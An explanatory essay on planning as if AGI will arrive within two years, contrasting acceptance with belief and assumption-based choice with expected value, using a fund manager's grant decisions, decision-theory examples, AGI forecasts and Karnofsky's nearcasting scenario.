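# Planning on the assumption that AGI is near: conditional reasoning when a major premise is assumed rather than believed

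## What it means to assume a forecast rather than believe it

In conditional planning, the planner treats a forecast as true while making a plan and works out what would be best to do if it were. People who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) often plan this way. AGI means AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work humans can, though forecasters set different thresholds for it. The usual premise is that AGI will arrive soon, such as within a year, within two years, or by 2030. The planner assumes the date first and leaves its likelihood for later.

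Suppose the manager of a small research fund, in December 2026, gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving within two years. She thinks it probably won't happen, but she spends an afternoon planning as if it were certain. She concludes that, on this premise, the fund's four-year doctoral grants would produce results too late to matter, but its six-month projects would produce them soon enough. One real forecaster, whose figures were debated on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027, defining it as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

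By the end of the afternoon the manager has accepted that if AGI arrives by the end of 2028, short projects are better to fund than doctorates. During the exercise she must apply the assumption consistently, so she cannot drop the doctorates because AGI is two years away and, in the same plan, count on an ordinary review of the fund in 2031. But she has not committed herself to saying that AGI is coming, telling a friend to leave a degree course, or even cutting the doctoral grants on Monday. The exercise also doesn't change her 25% estimate. If a colleague offers her a bet, the fair odds are still three to one against, so she should stake $1 to win $3 if AGI arrives in time.

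### Credence, belief and acceptance

The 25% is her credence, meaning how probable she thinks the claim is. The philosopher William Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, describes belief as a bundle of tendencies. Someone who believes a claim will tend to say yes when asked about it, to feel that it is so, to be surprised on learning that it is false, and to reason and act on it. The fund manager lacks most of these tendencies. Asked whether AGI will be here by the end of 2028, she answers "probably not", and she will not be surprised if it isn't. She reasons from the claim only within the exercise.

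The manager also can't choose what she believes. In Alston's example, nobody can simply decide to believe that the Blue Jays will win the pennant. Evidence changes beliefs and credences. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were furthest behind. After reading this, the manager might raise her credence from 25% to 35%. The premise of her exercise would not change, because she never based it on that kind of evidence.

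Philosophers call the attitude she took up acceptance. L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished it from belief in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). To accept a claim, in Cohen's definition as quoted by Alston, is to have or adopt "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p", and so to use p as a premise in some context whether or not one feels it to be true. One of the book's puzzles is whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors believe or what they accept. Michael Bratman drew a similar distinction in his work on planning, *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992), where he argued that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and unreasonable to accept it in another.

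Acceptance differs from belief because it is voluntary, tied to a context and judged by practical aims. Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* describes a lawyer who accepts a client's innocence while trying the case but believes, on the evidence, that the client is guilty. The lawyer chose to assume innocence for a professional reason and can drop the assumption at brunch with friends. Beliefs do not change with the setting in this way. Soter notes that it would be very odd to believe on Tuesdays, but not on Thursdays, that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun.

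One of Bratman's examples, which Fabio Paglieri reproduces in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, is closer to the fund manager's position. Someone planning building work has only a range of possible costs from each subcontractor. To decide whether they can afford to do the whole job at once, the planner assumes that every bill will come in at the top of its range. If the same planner were betting on the actual total, with the prize going to the closest guess, they would reason differently. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the consequences of a mistake are different. When planning the work, running out of money halfway through is much worse than splitting the job in two unnecessarily.

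Supposition asks even less. In 1929 Frank Ramsey described two people who are both in doubt about p and are arguing over "if p, will q?". They add p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge, Ramsey wrote, and argue on that basis about q. In terms of probability, how far they should accept the conditional equals the conditional probability of q given p:

P(q | p) = P(p and q) / P(p), provided that P(p) is above zero.

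Let p be "AGI arrives by the end of 2028" and q be "a doctoral grant made now pays off too late". The manager can consistently put P(q | p) at 0.9 and P(p) at 0.25. But it would be a mistake to treat 0.9 as the probability that p and q are both true, which is 0.25 × 0.9, or 0.225.

Proofs by David Lewis and Peter Gärdenfors, which Paglieri reviews, give a technical reason for the same caution. They show that, under weak conditions, accepting "if p then q" cannot amount to believing one more proposition with that content. Paglieri adapts Hannes Leitgeb's alternative, which treats accepting the conditional as a disposition. If the manager came to believe p, she would also believe q. She can have this disposition for years without ever using it to conclude q.

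An assumption goes further than a supposition because it guides what people do. It is a claim that a planner treats as true for a stated piece of planning, whatever the planner's credence in it. The manager was supposing while she traced consequences, but she is relying on an assumption if she lets the result decide how she spends the next quarter's money. Philosophers use these words differently. Robert Stalnaker uses "acceptance" for a family of attitudes that includes believing, assuming and supposing. Alston makes accepting stronger than assuming: to accept a claim is to regard it as true, whereas the captain of a football defence can line up against a particular play as a working hypothesis without taking a stand on whether it is coming. Alston's "assume" fits someone with 25% credence better than his "accept" does, and Bratman's context-bound acceptance describes much the same attitude.

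Paglieri doubts that Bratman found a separate attitude. The person planning the building work believes that top-of-range bills are unlikely but possible, believes that they would be ruinous, and wants to avoid ruin. Those beliefs and that desire are enough to explain the caution. The objection is a good one as philosophy of mind, and it also matters in practice. If probabilities and stakes are enough, a planner could weigh them directly by expected value (the value of an action in each case, multiplied by that case's probability and added up) and assume nothing. Yet Paglieri keeps a version of acceptance, as a readiness to act on a claim only when certain conditions hold, and observes that people tend to leave those conditions unstated. For the fund manager, they are arguably the part most worth writing down, because the two-year premise applies to this review of grants but not to her pension.

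### What a timeline is

The premise comes from a forecast, and an AGI forecast, or timeline, is usually a spread of probability over many years rather than a single date. For example, it might include some probability for 2027, some for 2028 and some for the distant future. Several numbers can summarize this spread. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is 50% likely to have arrived. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the years by which that probability reaches 10% and 90%, so the range between them holds 80% of the probability.

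These can lie decades apart. The philosopher Toby Ord works through a real case in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. It is a distribution by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates, but the shape is typical:

| Summary of the distribution | Year |
|---|---|
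| 10th percentile | 2027 |
| Mode | 2028 |
| Median | 2030 |
| 90th percentile | after 2050 |

The curve is lopsided because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could be delayed for a very long time. The long tail on the right puts the median later than the peak. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of AGI arriving by 2028, so a planner who wrote "2028, following Kokotajlo" would have assumed AGI would come sooner than Kokotajlo thought likely. The median also misleads. Ord points out that most listeners would take "four years" to mean something like three to five, when the forecaster meant a 10% chance within one year and a 10% chance of more than 25.

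Divided by US presidential terms, Kokotajlo's distribution put 28% on the current term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. Ord argues that it would be a mistake to act as if the next term were correct because it is the most likely, since that gives up any protection against an early arrival and any benefit from a late one. Ord also warns that uncertainty does not allow people to pick whichever date suits them, and compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as before because the experts find "no eruption" credible too. Both warnings apply to anyone who bases a whole plan on one assumed date. They apply much less to an afternoon's exercise, as long as the fund manager also works through other dates.

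### The spread of forecasts in late 2026

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave "minimal AGI" a 50% chance by 2028 in an interview with Hannah Fry. This is a comparatively low bar. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes it as an AI agent that can do the thinking most people ordinarily do. "Full AGI" would match everything human minds can do, including rare feats such as developing new scientific theories.

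As of October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, expects AGI in two to three years, which means roughly 2028 or 2029. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). He proposes testing for this by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. Five months earlier, he had forecast four years or even sooner (Axios, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026).

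The two founders' forecasts for AGI were some way apart, at least at the time of Legg's interview, but they look close because the founders define the term differently. Legg expected minimal AGI in about two years and full AGI three to six years after that. Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, but his threshold is something like Legg's full AGI, which Legg put five to eight years away.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at the same company, gives a later median of 2040 for "full automation". *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports the figure from a discussion with Erdil and Kokotajlo published on 27 November, but its summary does not define the term. Ord cites an earlier median of Erdil's, 2045 for the full automation of remote work, so the newer date may refer to something similar or to something harder. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the discussion, expects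 superintelligence by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

Both guests in that discussion estimated the probability that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, and Erdil puts it at around 20%. Kokotajlo can plan on that premise because he thinks it more likely than not. This is belief in a loose sense, though Alston is inclined to reserve the word "belief", when unqualified, for claims that leave no room for doubt. Erdil can plan on the premise only as an assumption. Patel writes that the two still agreed that the world needs a plan that makes sense on either number, and their disagreement would not stop them from drafting one together.

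People can call for action on a forecast they consider less likely than not. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. In the interview introduced in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he still argues that AI companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. Someone could reach this advice by weighing probabilities or by assuming the worst case and planning for it, and we can't tell which from the advice alone.

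People fix on one date partly because a whole distribution is hard to plan with. *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (Bratman 1992, reprinted 1999) begins from agents who have "serious resource limitations" and need to coordinate with others and with themselves over time. A manager who tried to draft a separate budget for every possible arrival year from 2027 to 2050 would probably finish none of them. A group needs a single date even more, because ten people with ten timelines cannot divide up the work until they settle on a common premise. Those who think the date is wrong can accept it for the meeting and keep their own view. Some events also call for preparation even though they probably won't happen. Ord's mayor needs an evacuation plan when the chance of an eruption is 20%, and has to suppose that the volcano erupts in order to write one.

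## How acting on an assumption differs from acting on expected value

After her afternoon of planning, the fund manager knows what would be best if AGI arrived within two years, but she still has to decide which grants to award. She could do what would be best in that case, or she could weigh it against the case in which AGI takes longer. These two decision rules can lead her to fund different projects even if her estimates stay the same.

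Let S be the claim that AGI arrives within two years, p her credence in S, and U(a, S) the value of an action a if S is true. The two rules are:

- Assuming S: choose the action with the highest U(a, S).
- Expected value: choose the action with the highest p·U(a, S) + (1 − p)·U(a, not S).

A planner who assumes S makes the same choice whether her credence in S is 2% or 98%, because only the expected-value rule includes that credence, p. In *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, Ross and Schroeder (2011) call acting on such an assumption "acting as if S" and define it as doing what would be rationally optimal on the supposition that S is true. The expected-value rule is a two-case version of the formula that Leonard Savage defended in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes Savage's theory as the best-known normative theory of choice under uncertainty.

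### Three ways to spend the same money

Suppose the manager can fund one of three programmes, and scores each by how much useful research it would produce. If AGI is near, the short programme would finish before it arrives, but the long one would barely have started. The long one would score highest if AGI came later. The mixed programme does some of each.

| Option | Value if AGI arrives within two years | Value if it does not |
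|---|---|---|
| Short project | 10 | 2 |
| Long project | 1 | 12 |
| Mixed programme | 7 | 8 |

If she assumes S, she looks only at the first column of numbers, finds that 10 is the highest, and funds the short project. To use expected value she needs both columns and her credence:

- Short: 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p
- Long: 1p + 12(1 − p) = 12 − 11p
- Mixed: 7p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − p

The long project and the mixed programme are equally good when 12 − 11p = 8 − p, which gives p = 0.4. The mixed programme and the short project are equally good when 8 − p = 2 + 8p, which gives p = 2/3. So the long project is best when p is below 0.4, the mixed programme is best when p is between 0.4 and 2/3, and the short project is best when p is above 2/3.

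| p | Short | Long | Mixed | Best by expected value | Loss from assuming S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 10.9 | 7.9 | Long | 8.1 |
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 8.7 | 7.7 | Long | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.5 | Mixed | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 8.4 | 3.2 | 7.2 | Short | 0 |

At p = 0.3, the fund loses 4.3 in expected value by assuming S, almost half of what it could have expected. At the manager's actual credence of 25%, it loses 5.25. The loss shrinks as p rises and reaches zero at p = 2/3.

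People who plan as if AGI were not coming are also making an assumption, though they may not notice it. A fund that keeps paying for long projects out of habit does well when p is low, but at p = 0.8 it gets 3.2 when it could have had 8.4.

At p = 0.5 the mixed programme beats both the short and the long project, even though it isn't the best choice in either case. If the manager knew that AGI was coming within two years, she would fund the short project, and if she knew that it wasn't, she would fund the long one. A planner who finds the best option in each case and then chooses between those two will never consider the mixed programme. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* includes a puzzle with the same structure. Some miners are all in one of two shafts, and the rescuer doesn't know which. The best choice is arguably to block neither shaft, even though the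 rescuer knows that someone with all the facts would block the one the miners are in.

The "not S" column covers AGI in 2029, AGI in 2045 and no AGI at all, and the long project would be worth a different amount in each case. The 12 therefore has to be an average over all the possibilities, weighted by how likely each is if AGI misses the two-year date. A manager who scores the long project on only the most convenient late date is making a second assumption in a calculation that was supposed to weigh the possibilities.

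### When both rules lead to the same choice

Savage described a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, so he buys without waiting for the result. Savage called this the sure-thing principle. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) quotes him as saying that he knew of almost no other principle for making decisions "that finds such ready acceptance".

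If action a is better than action b both when S is true and when S is false, then weighting the two advantages by p and 1 − p and adding them gives a positive number, so a has the higher expected value. Pearl (2016), in an article also called *The Sure-Thing Principle*, explains that each act's expected value is a weighted average of its values in the two cases, with the same weights for both acts. If the manager can rent identical computing time from two suppliers, she should choose the cheaper one whatever her timeline. Someone who assumed either S or its opposite would make the same choice.

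But a planner who has only assumed S can't tell whether the best action under S is also best if S is false. To find out, she has to examine that case too. Savage admitted, as Pearl notes, that it is "all too seldom" possible to settle a decision in the businessman's way. None of the three programmes in the manager's table is best in both cases.

The manager does not have to check every possible year separately. Baccelli and Hartmann extend the businessman's story to an election with three candidates, where buying is better if the Republican or the independent wins and worse if the Democrat wins. If buying is better on balance when he considers the Democrat and the independent together, he can combine that with the Republican case and buy. Similarly, the manager could show that a project is better if AGI arrives within two years and better on balance across all later dates, even if it is worse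 for some of them. She would still need some idea of how likely the later dates are to weigh them against each other.

The two rules also agree when the options differ in value only if S is true. Then U(a, not S) equals U(b, not S), those terms cancel, and the difference in expected value is

p × [U(a, S) − U(b, S)].

If two options differ only in how well they work when an assumption is true, their ranking is the same at any probability above zero. A mayor choosing between two existing evacuation routes can therefore assume that the volcano will erupt and pick the better route, whether the risk is 20% or 2%, because nobody uses either route if there is no eruption. But the mayor needs the probability to decide whether to build a third road, since the town pays for it whether or not the volcano erupts.

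Savage built this idea into the theory as an axiom, which decision theorists now usually mean when they refer to the sure-thing principle. In comparing two acts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a person can ignore any state of the world in which both acts have the same outcome. The economist Maurice Allais thought that rational people could break this rule. Michael Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* presents Allais's challenge as a lottery with 100 tickets:

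| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B because A guarantees them a million, but prefer D to C because they will probably win nothing either way and would like a chance at five million. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they should make no difference to either choice. Without those tickets, A is the same as C and B is the same as D, so no assignment of values to the prizes can make both preferences fit expected value.

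This matters for planners because assuming S turns a possibility into a certainty. Suppose one evacuation route would certainly save most of the town, while the other would probably save everyone but might jam. A mayor with Allais's preferences could choose the certain route when planning as if the eruption were definite, but the riskier route when treating it as a 20% chance. By expected value, switching would be a mistake, because the routes should rank the same in both cases. Those who side with Allais could reply that assuming the eruption changed something the mayor cares about.

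Finally, the rules agree when p is high enough, and how high that is depends on the stakes. Suppose a is better than b if S is true and worse if S is false. Then a has the higher expected value when

p / (1 − p) > (what a loses if S is false) / (what a gains if S is true).

Compared with the mixed programme, the short project gains 3 if AGI arrives in time and loses 6 if it doesn't. The manager therefore needs odds better than two to one on S to favour the short project, which means a probability above 0.667, as before.

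A credence can be high enough to act on even when it is well below 50%. In Titelbaum's umbrella example, the chance of rain is 30%. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day scores −1, getting wet without one scores −10, and the other two outcomes score 0. Taking the umbrella has an expected value of −0.7, against −3 for leaving it at home, so it is right to act as if it will rain while thinking that it probably won't. The umbrella is worth taking at any chance of rain above one in eleven. An early AGI date could likewise justify action at low odds if the right preparation would do enough good. The manager's figures don't justify it at a credence of 25%, because the short project would have to score more than 31 in the early case, rather than 10, to beat the long one.

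### When the choice affects the date

The example so far assumes that the manager's grants have no effect on when AGI arrives. Without that condition, even the sure-thing principle fails. Schwarz and Titelbaum both discuss a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The student reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass and also if he is going to fail, so he should not study. His mistake is to treat passing as already fixed, when it depends partly on whether he studies.

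Schwarz assigns a value to each outcome of the student's choice. Passing is worth 1 if he studies and 5 if he doesn't, while failing is worth −8 if he studies and −2 if he doesn't. Not studying is better whether he passes or fails. But suppose he has a 90% chance of passing if he studies and a 20% chance if he doesn't. Then the expected value of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and the expected value of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so he should study.

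The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made this correction general. In place of the plain probability of each state, Jeffrey's formula has the probability of that state given the act. For two cases it becomes

P(S | a)·U(a, S) + P(not S | a)·U(a, not S).

Jeffrey's own example was nuclear deterrence. A country is deciding whether to arm, and knows that its rival will do the same. War scores −100 if both are armed and −50 if neither is, while peace scores 0 with weapons and 50 without. Disarming looks better by 50 whether or not war comes. But someone who believes in deterrence might put the chance of war at 10% if the country arms and 80% if it disarms. Titelbaum calculates that arming then has an expected value of −10 and disarming −30. A reader can reject those probabilities and still accept the logic. If an act changes how likely each case is, comparing acts within each case ignores that effect.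 Jeffrey concluded in *The Sure Thing Principle* (1982) that the principle is acceptable only with qualifications.

Anyone who fixes "AGI in two years" as a premise and then considers slowing AI down runs into this problem. Take a government, which has more influence over the date than a small research fund does. It thinks that very early AGI would be dangerous, and it must choose between preparing for AGI and negotiating a slowdown. The scores here are for how well things turn out overall:

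| Option | AGI within two years | No AGI within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | −40 | 20 |
| Negotiate a slowdown | −50 | 10 |

Negotiating a slowdown takes money and attention away from preparation, so it scores 10 points lower whether AGI arrives within two years (−50 instead of −40) or not (10 instead of 20). A government that assumes AGI in two years will prepare, because on that premise the negotiations have already failed. Preparing also scores higher if AGI takes longer, but the sure-thing principle supports it only if the choice doesn't affect when AGI arrives. Suppose negotiating would cut the chance of AGI within two years from 60% to 30%. Preparing then has an expected value of 0.6 × (−40) + 0.4 × 20 = −16, while negotiating has an expected value of 0.3 × (−50) + 0.7 × 10 = −8, so negotiating is better. Its entire benefit comes from making AGI within two years less likely,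 which a government can't take into account if it assumes AGI will arrive by then.

Each option scores 60 points higher if AGI doesn't come early, and negotiating a slowdown lowers the score by 10 points, so negotiating is worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of early AGI by more than 10/60, or about 17 percentage points. Few organisations could do that. But a step that lowered the score by only 0.06 points would be worthwhile if it reduced the probability by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The manager's grants probably affect the date too little to matter, but a government or a leading AI company can't assume the same of its own actions. Forecasters sometimes allow for the effect of people's actions on the date, as Paul Christiano did when he gave odds that apply only if nobody slows down.

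A planner can repair the premise by choosing one that the available actions cannot affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. Her lifespan is a poor choice of state, because quitting changes it. Savage would have needed something like her body's propensity to react to smoking, which is the same whatever she decides. The government could likewise assume that AI development is on course for AGI within two years unless somebody slows it. Suppose this has a probability of 60%, and that a slowdown works half the time. If development is on course, preparing still scores −40, while negotiating has an even chance of −50 or 10, an average of −20. The government would therefore negotiate. Changing the premise from "AGI will arrive in two years" to "AGI is two years away on the current course" switches the decision from preparing to negotiating,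 even though the world and the expected values (−16 for preparing and −8 for negotiating) stay the same.

Jeffrey wanted states to be probabilistically independent of acts, but Pearl thinks this is stricter than necessary. An act can be a sign of something without causing it. If funds tend to switch to short projects when their contacts in AI companies become alarmed, the manager's own switch is some evidence that AGI is close, although it does nothing to bring AGI closer. In Pearl's version, the sure-thing principle holds as long as the choice of act does not itself change the probability of S, even if the two are correlated. Evidential decision theorists, who follow Jeffrey, count the correlation, and causal decision theorists don't. Schwarz reports that philosophers have argued about this for over 50 years without consensus. Planners can mostly ignore this dispute, because a slowdown would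 both cause a later date and be evidence of one, so each camp has to include its effect.

### The defence of assuming

Expected-value calculations also rely on assumptions, because nobody can calculate the expected value of every possibility, so the contrast with assuming S is less sharp than it may look from the problems above. Ross and Schroeder describe Renzo, who has 20 minutes to return a rented DVD. The express train costs $3 and will get him there on time. The Broadway train costs $2 but has only an even chance of stopping at the right station, and if it doesn't, he will pay a $5 fine. The Broadway train therefore costs him $4.50 on average, so he takes the express. In working this out, he treats many uncertain things as true, such as that the fare hasn't gone up, the train isn't running late and nobody will mug him on the way.

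Ross and Schroeder then add one of these possibilities to the calculation, a one in 10,000 chance that the scanner will reject Renzo's ticket and he will have to buy another. The table grows from four outcomes to eight. The average costs become $4.5002 and $3.0003, and Renzo still takes the express. If he tried to include everything that might go wrong, he wouldn't reach a decision before the shop closed. He also can't assess every simplification first, because each assessment would need its own simplifications. Savage accepted that uncertain consequences have to "play the role of sure consequences" in any decision table that people can use.

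Expected-value reasoning therefore contains assumptions too. The manager assumed that the short project would finish on time and that her scores were about right. She has to decide which uncertain claims to treat as settled and which to weigh. Treating claims as settled saves considerable work in a large plan. Ten separate yes-or-no uncertainties produce 1,024 combinations, and assuming an answer to five of them leaves 32. In the manager's three-option table, assuming S saves her only three scores and a few lines of arithmetic.

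The probability of the disregarded possibility also matters. Julia Staffel's *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* describes a popular view that people have outright beliefs as well as credences because outright beliefs let them disregard small probabilities of error. Renzo disregarded one chance in 10,000. A manager who assumes AGI will arrive within two years, while giving that a 25% chance, disregards a 75% chance that it won't. Ross and Schroeder's argument doesn't cover the manager's case. They hold that a disposition to treat a claim as true would usually do more harm than good unless the evidence significantly favours the claim. There may be harmless exceptions, but finding them would use up the effort that the shortcut was meant to save.

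Ross and Schroeder were writing about belief, which works automatically and across many situations, but the manager chose her premise on purpose, for one afternoon. Palmira argues in *Reasoning simplifying attitudes* that acceptance and imagination can simplify reasoning just as belief can, and neither requires the manager to think the claim likely. That seems enough to justify the exercise, but it doesn't justify awarding the grants on the result, because the money is spent whether she believed the premise or only accepted it.

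Another defence is that the probabilities are missing or in dispute, as they certainly are for AGI. Kokotajlo puts the odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil puts them at around 20%. If they used these odds as rough stand-ins for p in the manager's table, Erdil would fund the long project, and Kokotajlo would fund the mixed programme or the short project, depending on how far above 50% his estimate was. They could still agree on all six scores, and working from shared assumptions would help them do that. They would also see that they disagree about the grants only because they disagree about p.

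The manager needs less precision than this defence suggests. She only has to know whether p is below 0.4, not whether it is 0.22 or 0.31. Even if p rose to 0.35, the long project would still be the best choice, with an expected score of 8.15 against 7.65 for the mixed programme. She also can't keep probability out of the decision by refusing to estimate it. If she funds the short project because nobody knows when AGI will come, she makes a choice that her own scores support only if p is at least two-thirds.

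The best argument for assuming S is that an expected-value calculation requires the same work. The sum includes U(a, S) for every option, and the way to estimate those values is to suppose that S is true and work out what would follow. The manager filled in one column of the table in an afternoon, and she could fill in the other by spending another afternoon supposing that AGI takes longer. This works only if she writes down a score for every option. If she records only "short project best", she loses the 7 for the mixed programme, which could decide the expected-value comparison.

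High stakes test all of these defences. Ross and Schroeder describe Sarah, who has been told that the fridge holds an almond butter sandwich on the right and a peanut butter one on the left. When a friend with no allergies asks for almond butter, Sarah hands over the sandwich on the right without hesitating. When her nephew, who has a severe peanut allergy, visits, she gives him tuna, although he would slightly prefer almond butter and her evidence about the sandwiches is the same. Suppose that giving him the wrong sandwich would be a million times worse than giving him his second choice. Sarah would then need odds of a million to one to justify giving him the almond butter, so being 99% sure would be far from enough.

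The same thing can happen with grants. Suppose the long project is the only work on a serious disease, and that it would score 120 rather than 12 if AGI takes longer. The short project is then the best choice only when p is above about 0.93. At 90%, a planner could reasonably say she believed AGI was coming within two years, but she would still do better to fund the long project, whose expected value is 12.9 against 9.2 for the short one.

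Sarah doesn't do this arithmetic. On Ross and Schroeder's account, she tends by default to treat what she was told about the sandwiches as true, but stops when the harm a mistake could do is obvious, as it is with a boy with a peanut allergy in front of her. A planner who has assumed S has deliberately stopped thinking about the cases in which S is false, which are the ones where her mistakes would show up. The disease project would appear in the planner's notes with a score of 1, and she would have no reason to look at the 120.

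## Stating the assumption so that a plan can follow from it

"AGI arrives within two years" was precise enough for the fund manager to rule out four-year doctorates, but she couldn't write a budget from it. She would still need to know what the AI can do, how much it costs to run, when it arrives and what else has changed by then. Two colleagues could accept the same sentence, fill those gaps differently and come back with incompatible plans. She can close most of the gaps by writing five entries before she starts:

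| What to state | The manager's entry |
|---|---|
| The event | A company finishes training an AI system and begins using it internally |
| The threshold | The system matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, whatever it costs to run |
| The date | December 2028 |
| What stays as it is today | The fund's budget, its legal duties and the six weeks it takes to sign a grant |
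| What is left open | Which company builds it, whether the public knows, and how governments react |

The event needs its own entry because a company might train a system months before announcing or selling it. She also picks a single month for the main plan, because "within two years" includes next month, which would be too soon for a six-month project to help. She can repeat the exercise with an earlier month. But her 25% credence applies to the whole period up to the end of 2028, and the event is much less likely to happen in December 2028 itself.

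While she plans, she can rely on anything in the fourth row, but not on a particular answer to anything in the fifth. For example, if she hasn't settled which company builds AGI, her plan can't depend on a partnership with a particular company.

### One sentence, two definitions

The manager's threshold is close to "Exceptional AGI", the threshold that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses for Google DeepMind's safety research. One of the forecasts the paper reviews is by Tom Davidson, who defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than a human.

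Suppose AGI arrives in December 2028 by the Exceptional AGI definition. It might cost more to run than a researcher's salary, and it might still fail at some part of a research project. The fund should expect to keep paying people in 2029, and perhaps to buy AI time for the few problems that justify the price. If AGI arrives by Davidson's definition instead, software could do any desk research the fund pays for after that month, at the same price or less. The manager should then postpone whatever desk research can wait and save the money for AI labour. Before 2029 she should pay for results that people need sooner, and for physical work that software can't do, such as collecting samples. A third definition, from surveys of AI researchers, requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This weakens even the case for collecting samples early.

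The probability has to come from a forecast that uses the same definition. It would be a mistake to combine Shane Legg's 50% probability of "minimal AGI" by 2028 with the consequences of Davidson's much more demanding version.

A precise threshold can still be the wrong one. In a version of the Turing test that Shah and colleagues describe, three judges each interview an AI and three people, spending two hours with each. The AI passes if at least two judges take it for a human. Anyone could tell whether a system had passed, but the manager couldn't learn from the result whether doctorates are still worth funding. She would learn more from a threshold such as "can complete a project from the fund's own list as well as the grantee would, for less than the grant".

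Even a threshold that sounds concrete can be hard to judge. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's January prediction that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Months later, after AI had proved dozens of theorems, the author first decided that the prediction had clearly failed, then found the case more ambiguous. The manager could avoid some of this ambiguity by asking a colleague to judge a few borderline cases before she adopts a threshold.

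### Nearcasting

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, named this kind of planning "AI strategy nearcasting" and gave a worked example. Nearcasting means trying to answer strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world otherwise fairly similar to today's. Transformative AI is usually taken to mean AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Karnofsky was trying to decide what to do, including which grants to make, and found that many actions that would help on one theory of how AI will develop would do harm on another. Choosing between the theories was hard when transformative AI might be decades away.

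The name "nearcasting" comes from election forecasting. The website FiveThirtyEight published a "Now-Cast" of who would win if the election were held that day, which is easier to estimate than who will win on election day. Karnofsky thought imagining transformative AI today went a bit far, so he imagined it arriving soon instead.

Karnofsky claimed three benefits for nearcasting, and called all of them speculative. First, planners can start by working out what would be best if transformative AI came soon, then ask how a later arrival would change the answer. Second, nearcasting directs attention to scenarios that are easy to picture and where the stakes are high, because an early arrival would leave little time to think. Third, planners can repeat the exercise every few years and learn from how their conclusions change. Karnofsky didn't think this was a good feedback loop, but thought it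 was better than most of the available ones.

The third benefit is the weakest. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the 2025 predictions in the group's scenario *AI 2027* with what happened, and finds that progress on the quantitative measures ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. This kind of check can show that a forecast was wrong, but comparing a nearcast from 2022 with one from 2026 shows only that the advice has changed, which might mean that it has improved or just that opinion has moved.

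Karnofsky's example is a fictional AI company called Magma, which he borrowed from an analysis by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. They train their systems by trial and error, with people rewarding good behaviour on many tasks, and nobody can say much about what happens inside the resulting models. AI has many new commercial uses, but it can't yet fully automate science, and the world economy isn't growing by more than 30% a year.

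Magma can also delay deploying a system by 6 to 24 months for safety without a competitor releasing a similar but less safe one in the meantime. It might have this time because it is well ahead, or because its closest competitors are just as cautious. With this much time, Magma has to decide which safety measures are worth the delay. If it had no time to spare, it could only choose between deploying its system and letting someone else go first, and if it had unlimited time, it could wait until it was sure the system was safe.

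Two people who later worked through the same scenario put Magma's chance of avoiding a catastrophe caused by AI at 25% and 56%, respectively. They had fixed the arrival date and the available delay in advance, so their estimates must differ for some other reason, such as how hard they think it is to make AI safe.

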